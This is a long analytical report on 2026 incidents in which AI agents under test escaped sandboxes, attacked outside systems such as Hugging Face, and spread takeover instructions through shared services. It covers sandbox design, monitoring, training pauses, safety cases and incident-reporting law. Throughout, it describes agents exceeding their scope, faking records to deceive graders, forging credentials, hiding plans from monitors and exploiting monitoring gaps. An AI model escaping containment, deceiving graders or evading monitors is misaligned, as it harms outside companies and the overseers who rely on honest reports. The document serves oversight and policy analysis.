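Green raises a different problem, which separate sandboxes may not solve. OpenAI's agents left instructions for one another in a shared package service, which changed what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green calls this "the two halves of a worm". A worm is a malicious program that copies itself between computers. Here, one half is a message that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the message on. He argues that ordinary personal agents could also spread such a message through email or a shared document.

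He cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on hidden instructions that copy themselves, though he knows of no case outside research. Anthropic came across the danger by accident. In February, one of its researchers wrote a prompt that got Claude to send out a user's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Staff discussed the prompt on Slack until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff then added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

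Tests can address Green's argument fairly simply, by removing every place where one agent can write and another can read, but this takes more care than it seems to. Docker's documentation for its agent sandboxes describes a shared store of skills, the instructions and scripts that agents reuse. A sandbox with permission to change the store can alter what an agent in another sandbox later does. Someone who set up such a store for convenience might not think of it as a connection between sandboxes.

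Training is harder to isolate because the runs are meant to affect one another. If the model finds a trick that earns a reward in one run, later versions may use it without receiving any message. Network controls can't prevent that, so developers have to find the trick and stop rewarding it.

Green's objection is much stronger for personal agents. People want these agents to read email and edit shared documents, so a sandbox that blocked all contact would make them useless. A sandbox can still limit the damage each agent does, but something else has to stop the agents from obeying messages they should not trust.

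### Does a sealed test still tell us enough?

Stronger isolation can make a test less realistic. AISI gave its July agents internet access because real attackers look for tools online. If a sealed test leaves those tools out, a model may seem less capable than it is, and its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak.

This is a serious drawback, but testers have options between an open connection and a bare machine. They can load common tools in advance, store a copy of part of the web, and build imitation companies for agents to attack. AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra used only simulated targets and still revealed frequent unrequested attacks, without putting any outsider at risk.

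Simulations are less reliable for predicting an agent's real-world behaviour because some models detect them, as Anthropic's newer ones did. But connecting an agent to the real internet to observe that behaviour would put other people at risk without their consent, which is hard to justify when the agent's task is to attack something.

By 1 October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. It could then resume most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). That suggests much of its testing did not need the freedom its agents had in July, although AISI calls this only the first phase.

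Testers can also reduce the conflict by running the sealed test first. If the model can carry out a dangerous attack there, its developer knows the model needs strong safeguards and would learn little more by giving it internet access. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the model may only have lacked a tool. The testers could then add that tool, or a single controlled connection, and run the test again.

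## Should agents have less freedom during tests, and when should a failure stop the work?

Even a strong sandbox may have an undiscovered flaw, so testers could also limit the agents inside it, for example by shortening the runs or giving agents a way to quit. But an agent under tight limits may perform worse than it would if a real attacker were using it, and developers rely on test results to decide how well to protect a model.

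### What each limit would have done in July

The table gives a judgement of how each limit would have affected the attack on Hugging Face.

| Limit | Likely effect on the attack | Effect on what the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter runs and smaller reasoning budgets | Ends many runs early, but the message board outlives them | May hide what a patient attacker could do |
| Fewer agents sharing a service | Keeps each discovery within a small group | None, if the test is meant to score agents one at a time |
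| Fewer tools and credentials | Large for the package service, small for credentials | Depends on what a real attacker would have |
| An accepted way to report an impossible task | Gives stuck agents an alternative to looking for help | Agents may abandon tasks they could solve |
| Human approval before outside contact | None, unless a barrier enforces it | None for tasks that need no outside contact |

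Agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server about 91 hours after the start of the earliest July runs that Wijk and colleagues examined. A three-day limit would have ended those runs by 21:00 on 10 July, a few hours before the break-in began. But by then the 14 working credentials were already on the message board, where agents in newer runs could have found them. A time limit is much more effective if staff also wipe every shared service between batches.

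Testers can use their results to decide how long a run should be. Suppose a model solves 40% of its tasks within 10 hours, 48% within 20 and 49% within 40. Another 40 hours would probably change the estimate very little, but would give agents more time to look for a way out of the sandbox. If the score is still rising quickly at 40 hours, stopping there would underestimate the model's ability, and longer runs are worth doing in the strongest sandbox available.

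The number of agents running at once matters less than the number that can communicate with each other. If OpenAI had given each group of 50 agents its own package service, with no storage shared between groups, one agent's request for help could have reached at most 49 others. A group could still have attacked Hugging Face, but it would have had to find the flaws and credentials without help from other groups. Separating the groups would not have made the test less useful, because OpenAI wanted to know what each agent could do alone.

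### Letting agents give up

Claude quit every time in Anthropic's replay once it had a way to. OpenAI plans to train this behaviour into its own models. It says its graders will increasingly assess how an agent completed a task, and will reward agents that correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely.

A scoring scheme shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for solving a task and 0.5 for correctly reporting a broken one. If it thinks its task is 80% likely to be broken and gives itself a 10% chance of solving it, it expects 0.4 points from reporting and 0.1 from carrying on, so it should stop. If it thinks the task is 10% likely to be broken and gives itself a 30% chance of solving it, it expects 0.05 points from reporting and 0.3 from carrying on, so it should continue. Rewarding reports therefore needn't make agents give up on tasks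 that are merely hard.

But if the first agent also has a 60% chance of getting a passing score by cheating, cheating earns it 0.6 points on average, more than either honest choice. The way out is attractive only if the grader also catches and penalises cheating. The grader must also know which tasks are broken, and the developer often doesn't know this for tasks that no model has solved.

The option to quit could also make a model look less capable than it is, because it might abandon tasks it could finish, by accident or on purpose. Testers can check for this by rerunning a sample of the abandoned tasks without the option. They could also include tasks they know are solvable and count how many the agents abandon.

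### Asking before going outside

A rule requiring agents to ask a person before contacting an outside system would not have stopped the July attack by itself. The agents already knew they were out of scope, and they reached the internet through flaws rather than through a channel where someone could have refused. An approval rule works only if a barrier blocks access until a person approves the request.

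Requiring human approval would also take a lot of people. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had asked for approval once an hour, staff would have received 20 requests a minute. OpenAI's coding product Codex has an auto-review mode, in which another model examines actions that need extra permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July attack, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. Such a reviewer could handle routine requests and leave only the doubtful ones to people.

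The AISI case is a better fit for approval because its agents had legitimate internet access. A reviewer could have let them download tools while blocking attempts to register accounts or contact strangers.

### The danger of measuring too little

The safeguards a company applies to a model can depend on these measurements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that on 7 August the company decided Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI then began monitoring all of Astra's tool use and required its strictest security for the model. If restricted tests had made Astra look less capable, OpenAI might have applied weaker safeguards.

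This is a good reason to test hacking without a classifier that blocks it, but not to remove every safeguard. A monitor that steps in only when an agent leaves its assigned targets doesn't lower the score for attacking those targets. Neither does separating agents from one another or giving each its own credential. July's tests lacked all of these protections, and OpenAI could have had them without learning any less about what its models could do.

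Too much freedom can also distort the result. In July, OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag, so a model could have received credit for exploits it never built and looked more capable than it was.

The production system prompt is a harder case, because it made the models far less likely to attack infrastructure but may also make them less willing to hack their assigned target. Testers could run the same tasks with and without the prompt. The score with it estimates what an ordinary customer's agent would do, and the score without it estimates what someone could do after getting around the prompt. A developer needs both scores, but only the run without the prompt needs the tightest isolation.

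### How OpenAI monitors its agents now

Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its employees' coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. In the system it described on 18 August, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token. When they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole run. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

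OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the company requires it whenever the model is used with tools. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended this wider requirement to every internal deployment of a frontier model that uses tools.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a problem. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

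This means whoever wants to continue has to justify it. On 19 July, it would have cut the delay between the alert and the first stopped runs by about five hours.

One weakness of the rule is that "false positive" can mean either that nothing happened or that what happened was acceptable. Responders used the second meaning to excuse the scanning on 27 June. The rule will prevent a repeat only if OpenAI defines beforehand which behaviour is unacceptable in every test. OpenAI says it is developing a list of triggers by severity, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised contact between runs.

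False alarms will also make the rule harder to apply. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agents, ten of which do something dangerous. A monitor catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless runs. Staff receive about 109 alerts, of which only nine are real. When about 92% of alerts are false, people soon start to assume the next one is false too. A deadline helps because staff who are still unsure when it passes must stop the work, but it also means that a poor monitor can halt a lot of harmless work.

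A paged responder might also be asleep or busy. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered, and it eventually aims to have fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing is monitored, so the total computing power used for monitoring is unknown. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

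### Would the monitor have caught the July attack?

OpenAI says the new system would have paged its staff more than a day before the breach. It bases this claim on running the system on old records, and no outsider has confirmed it. The claim also leaves the exact time of the page unclear, which matters because the agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into the application on Modal on 9 July, before entering Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. A page on 10 July would fit OpenAI's description but would have come too late for the Modal customer.

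Independent evidence about the older system is mixed. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its monitoring of internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a weakness that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring.

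The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI says it has since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. Their findings don't refute the claim about July, but they show that an agent might get past a monitor as well as a sandbox.

The monitor's usefulness also depends on whether models keep writing down what they intend. July's agents were very open about their plans, even plans to deceive a grader. OpenAI says in its November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Training can make this worse. If a grader penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders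 never see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

### The pauses

OpenAI had stopped work over an agent's conduct before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes how the company paused its employees' access to a model trained for very long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access once it had built new tests and begun monitoring whole runs.

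The company's later stops were larger.

| Stop | What OpenAI stopped | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Frontier models in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a way to the internet | Staff cleared each workload separately |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
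| Announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August, while OpenAI gathered more evidence of alignment |
| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Attacks by its own agents, followed by repairs |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued during the August pause, as did work on products. Many of Astra's workloads were still paused on 18 August because they did not yet meet the new security rules. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the July attack.

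OpenAI paused frontier model training after the incident of 20 September and resumed it on 1 October, after 11 days. To decide whether it could restart, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's admission that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They used previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI fixed what they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

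One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have now released one, so the pause also made some other companies' systems safer.

These tests are better evidence for restarting than the checks of early July, when three failed requests preceded a new escape. But finding and fixing many holes doesn't show how many are left. In the statement The Tribune quotes, OpenAI says only that it found no way to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. There could still be difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. The restart therefore depended partly on the monitors, which need independent testing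 as much as the sandbox does.

If two teams look for flaws separately, a developer can roughly estimate how many both missed. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are the same. The usual estimate of the total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. The teams have found 14 different flaws, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, and the findings of agents built on similar models would overlap even more. Still, the developer would learn more from this estimate than from a list of repairs alone.

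Anthropic also stopped some work during the summer, including its higher-risk training environments and external cybersecurity evaluations. All four of its known break-ins had happened during evaluations of that kind. It separately delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any incident.

### How much should stop?

How much work should stop depends on what has failed. If one agent acts outside its scope but the barrier holds, ending that run may be enough. If an agent gets through a barrier, every run behind the same barrier is at risk, so all of them should stop until someone understands how it got through. If training may have rewarded the behaviour, the training has to stop too, because repairing the sandbox would leave the cause in the model.

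When OpenAI made its repair in early July, it treated a failure of the last kind as a failure of a single service. The two-week pause in August suited the problem better because OpenAI used it to change both the environment and the training.

Before restarting work, the developer should address the failure that caused the stop by naming the assumption that turned out to be false and explaining what has replaced it. The developer should then have an agent at least as capable as the ones that escaped try to break the replacement.

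### Safety cases before training

On 29 September, two days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run. The nuclear and aviation industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Unlike an incident rule, the proposal would require developers to make this argument before work begins.

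For a training run, the argument might be that agents are unlikely to attack outsiders, that they could not get out if they tried, and that staff would stop them quickly if they did. These correspond to the proposal's three parts, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists as alignment training, containment and monitoring. Among other things, developers should:

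- clean up training tasks and penalise models that exploit the test environment
- use versions of the model from the training run itself to attack the sandbox and every service it can reach
- keep records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them
- measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which training must stop

Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. They would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

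The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted. On 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to its next stage.

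A safety case written on 7 July, before OpenAI restarted its tests, might have helped, because its author would have had to explain why agents that had just taken over the package service should have access to it again. But OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" its sandbox before the attack, and a confident author could have cited those tests. Because a safety case is only as reliable as the attempts to disprove it, the attacks by agents are the most valuable part of the proposal.

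Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the plan would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried out all of it, but still not enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the vetoes are not all held at one level of management. He wants blocked attempts to count as incidents too, which would be useful because they are far more common than escapes, and tracking them would show much sooner whether a model was getting worse.

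Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes the more basic objection that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. He thinks it should train only if it can guarantee that nobody outside the company will be harmed. Mowshowitz would accept some risk if the possible damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it.

No developer can honestly give an absolute guarantee, but Heelan is right that if safe training is slower or less effective, the developer should bear that difficulty, because strangers have not agreed to share it. OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to his view by concluding that frontier training should have no live internet access.

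### Three objections to stopping

A careful developer that pauses its work may fall behind its competitors. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. It has not published a figure for that cost. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that does not include delayed research.

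The known delays were short. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after it announced the August pause. It is hard to argue that an 11-day stop made a developer lose to its competitors, although a rule that stopped training after every failure could cause much longer delays. Anthropic's six-week delay, whatever its cause, also suggests that a developer can wait without immediately losing its competitive position.

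Shared rules would further reduce the disadvantage of stopping, because every developer would stop for the same reasons. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds that a developer could pass only by showing that its safeguards were good enough. The main condition for the first threshold would be that people can still monitor the model. The proposal measures capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. But it doesn't settle how to enforce the thresholds, and according to TechCrunch, outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published.

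Stopping tests can also leave dangers unmeasured. OpenAI's employees found new failures in the long-running model only because they were using it. A company that halted all such work might learn less about its models during the pause than it hoped. In August, OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so that the most useful measurements resumed earliest.

If a developer halts the tests that would reveal a dangerous ability, it should also pause the model's training and release until those tests resume. A model whose abilities are unmeasured is most dangerous when its developer continues to train or release it, because the danger remains without the tests that would warn of it.

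The hardest objection to answer is that a developer has a conflict of interest when it decides whether its own work can restart. In September OpenAI chose the tests, supplied the attacking agents, ran the monitors and decided that the results were good enough. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work when the risk is unacceptable, but it also decides what is unacceptable. Its Safety Advisory Group is internal, and the managers who would have vetoes under its proposal work for the company. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board is more independent but still belongs to the same organisation.

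OpenAI has sometimes acted against its short-term interest. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. Yet in July the company restarted its cybersecurity tests only a day after rebuilding the package service.

The timing of the September evidence makes it harder to know which of these examples to trust. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not publish its main account of the containment tests, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, until three weeks later, on 23 October. By then, it was too late for an outsider who found a fault in the argument to prevent the restart.

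## Who should be told about a failure, and who should investigate it?

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. California already had a law on AI incidents. But according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, state official Jonathan Snow told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI also decided which outsiders could investigate and which dates they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from what they published.

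This arrangement might do little harm if the failures of 2026 were isolated mistakes, because each developer could fix its own. But if the failures share causes, someone has to compare reports from several developers. In July that happened only because Anthropic alerted Irregular, which then warned its other customers.

### What the laws cover

The law Snow was applying is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

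- access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that is unauthorised and results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The last item does not apply within an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

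New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, calls the two states' definitions of an incident identical, but New York's reporting deadline is much shorter. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident once it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred.

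The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

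| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Do near misses count? | Only dangerous deception of the developer | Only dangerous deception of the developer | Not if they cause none of the listed harms |
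| Do failures before release count? | Yes | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | Doubtful for a model never placed on the EU market |

In both states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York kept both this rule and the provision on deception when it amended its law in March.

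### Was the attack on Hugging Face reportable?

Three of California's four definitions require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Nobody has reported any of these, so only deception remains.

California's AI law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, such as a test that gives a model a secret goal and checks whether it hides it. That exclusion probably does not apply to ExploitGym, which tested whether agents could exploit a particular flaw in a program, because OpenAI wanted the agents to attack software, not to deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore seems to describe the exclusion too broadly when it says the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

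It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. Some faked entries in their own records to fool a grader, but the known examples were small experiments. The later attack on OpenAI's systems may fit the definition better, because the agents forged administrator credentials. A forged credential deceives the system that checks it, although a court might decide that the law covers only deceiving people.

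Even then, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 does not define "materially". A lawyer for the state could argue that agents able to break into several companies without supervision had shown such an increase, while OpenAI's lawyer could answer that stealing information about a test is far less serious than killing 50 people or causing a billion dollars of damage.

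Snow's answer was therefore defensible but not obviously correct. He also gave it 16 days before the independent investigators published their findings about the faked records. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but this incident may still have been reportable.

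In Gluck's summary of SB 53, loss of control is reportable if it causes "loss of property", a definition that might have covered what the agents took from Hugging Face. The enacted definition leaves property out, although the legislature did include property damage in the act's whistleblower chapter, where it counts if it results from unauthorised access to a model's weights.

The same arguments would apply in New York, but RAISE covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. GPT-5.6 Sol has customers there, but nearly all the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model. If OpenAI neither built nor ran that model in New York, the law might not cover most of the attack.

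The EU's rules fit the facts best, because entering a company's production servers and taking its credentials is a serious cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense. OpenAI signed the code of practice in 2025, and it discovered the breach on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. But the Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, so OpenAI could argue that it didn't cover the research model. That argument is weaker because a small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

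### When the deadline starts

If the attack had been reportable, the deadline would have depended on which discovery counted. The dates below assume that the law covered each event, contrary to the state's view.

| What OpenAI's staff found | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents were using the package service to get into the research network | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: agents had taken over the package service | 8 July | 20 July |
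| 20 July: the agents had attacked Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, sooner after discovering the attack than either deadline would have required. A reporting law would have made a difference only if it had covered what OpenAI's staff saw in June. In that case, OpenAI would have had to report 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers under New York's deadline, and by the day after they entered under California's.

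A report in June might not have prevented anything, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test. But anyone filing a report has to describe the incident plainly and explain why it qualifies, so somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down that agents were exchanging messages and breaking into the network. The people who repaired the package service a week later did not know about the messages.

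A case in Australia involved a longer delay after discovery. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed in October. Even if OpenAI found out on 31 August, it took ten days to tell the government, more than three times New York's limit. It would have met California's limit only if it found out on or after 26 August.

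Neither state's law would have helped Australia much. Access to a portal does not by itself injure anyone, and a report would have gone to an American state office, not the government whose system the agents had entered. That government most urgently needs to know, because it may have to replace credentials or warn patients while the developer is still working out what happened.

### Who else finds out

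Reports under SB 53 are confidential. The California Legislature wrote in the act that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The state may share a report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined. New York will publish its first summary in 2028.

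Victims are missing from this list. KQED notes that California already requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, but that duty falls on a company like Hugging Face, not on the developer whose agents broke in. A company can't disclose a breach it hasn't noticed, and at least two of Claude's victims learned of theirs only when Anthropic told them.

Other developers also need to be told about failures, and an annual summary would reach them too late and with too little detail. Suppose two developers report in March that agents reached the internet from the same supplier's test environment. A summary published the following January might list two incidents involving internet access without naming the supplier. A third customer could use the same environment all year without knowing about the problem. An immediate warning to the supplier's customers would be far more useful, and it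 wouldn't have to name the developers that reported the problem.

Public databases do not fill this gap. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) found that the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harm from released systems, not near misses. Most of the sandbox failures of 2026 happened before release, and several did little visible harm.

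The companies' internal procedures also vary. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes OpenAI's account of its formal response plans, which include escalation thresholds and on-call staff. The institute found no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. Even with its plans, OpenAI did not get the early warnings to the people who needed them.

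### Changing what counts

On 22 August, Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI wanted SB 53 amended. The company proposed that developers monitor models in training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This was a considerable change, because OpenAI had opposed an earlier, stricter California bill.

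The word "could" matters because it would include some near misses. The proposal would clearly cover Claude's intrusions and the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover the agents that filled a public German wiki with posts, since a public wiki contains little confidential information. It also might not cover the June takeover of OpenAI's own package service, which was the most useful warning. The amendment would need to require both monitoring for incidents and reporting them.

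The FRONTIER bill in Congress goes further. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and three of the bill's four definitions of such an incident require no harm. This is closer to how the nuclear industry treats precursors.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to change as threats change. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and several co-authors, also treats SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

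A better test for reporting would be whether an agent in training or testing acted on a system that its environment was meant to keep it from reaching. Investigators can usually establish that from logs, whereas staff could argue at length about whether an incident "materially increased catastrophic risk" when they should be dealing with it. The test should also cover agents that use permitted internet access to exceed their assigned scope, because otherwise it would miss AISI's July case.

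Such a rule need not overwhelm the authorities, since Anthropic's first review of its test runs found only six to report. Attempts that a barrier blocks are far more common, so developers could report those as regular totals. If blocked attempts tripled after a new model arrived, regulators would have a warning before an attempt succeeded.

### An investigation by invitation

SB 53 requires reports but not independent investigations. The independent account of the July attack exists because OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in.

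OpenAI first offered Wijk and colleagues two days at its offices at the end of July. They returned twice in August, first with questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and again after they pointed out that the records were incomplete. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, some of which were also in the first set. It had found these by searching for agents that used the main message board.

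This improved the evidence considerably, because records selected for signs of a break-in can't show how many other agents used the board without joining the attack. The investigators could not have fixed that problem if OpenAI had held them to the original two days.

Other limits stayed in place. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine the company's response or planned repairs. Mission Local's September article quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought the report was good but "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

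Calvin's criticism is fair. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is among the most important facts about the attack, and the public knows about it only from OpenAI. The independent report describes in detail how the agents organised themselves but includes very little about why people failed to stop them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general terms of the arrangement. It limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. In return, the investigators could attach a statement about what was missing. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

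The evidence was unusually hard to trust. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the service that stored it. Wijk and colleagues found no successful attempt to alter the messages but could not rule one out. Some of the agents' own records also contained faked results.

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as harmless. The copy summarising the episode did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

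Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement by saying that they could not have examined so much material in the time they had without AI, and that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable. OpenAI's staff answered questions during a busy period and supplied more data on request. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They write that this influenced judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. There is little reason to doubt those claims, which were unflattering to OpenAI. But an investigator who depends on companies for future access will find it difficult to insist on the questions a company least wants to answer.

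### What METR thinks an investigation needs

METR proposed a standard for investigating serious incidents in late July, before the work at OpenAI began. According to The Decoder, it wanted outsiders to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. They would establish how the agents behaved, then trace that behaviour to its causes in training. The table compares the access METR wanted with what its investigators received.

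| What METR asked for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had deactivated the research model |
| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 records, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data | Outside the agreed scope |
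| A judgement on whether planned repairs address the cause | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators could therefore describe the attack much better than they could explain it. No one outside OpenAI has tested its theory that training had rewarded agents for getting past technical limits. METR suggests testing such a theory by removing particular parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For example, researchers could train two copies of a smaller model on the same tasks, reward only one for getting past limits, and compare how often each copy probes its surroundings.

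METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts. This seems a good compromise, provided the full investigation still happens. The public tends to lose interest after the first report, and a developer has little reason to invite the investigators back.

### An accident board

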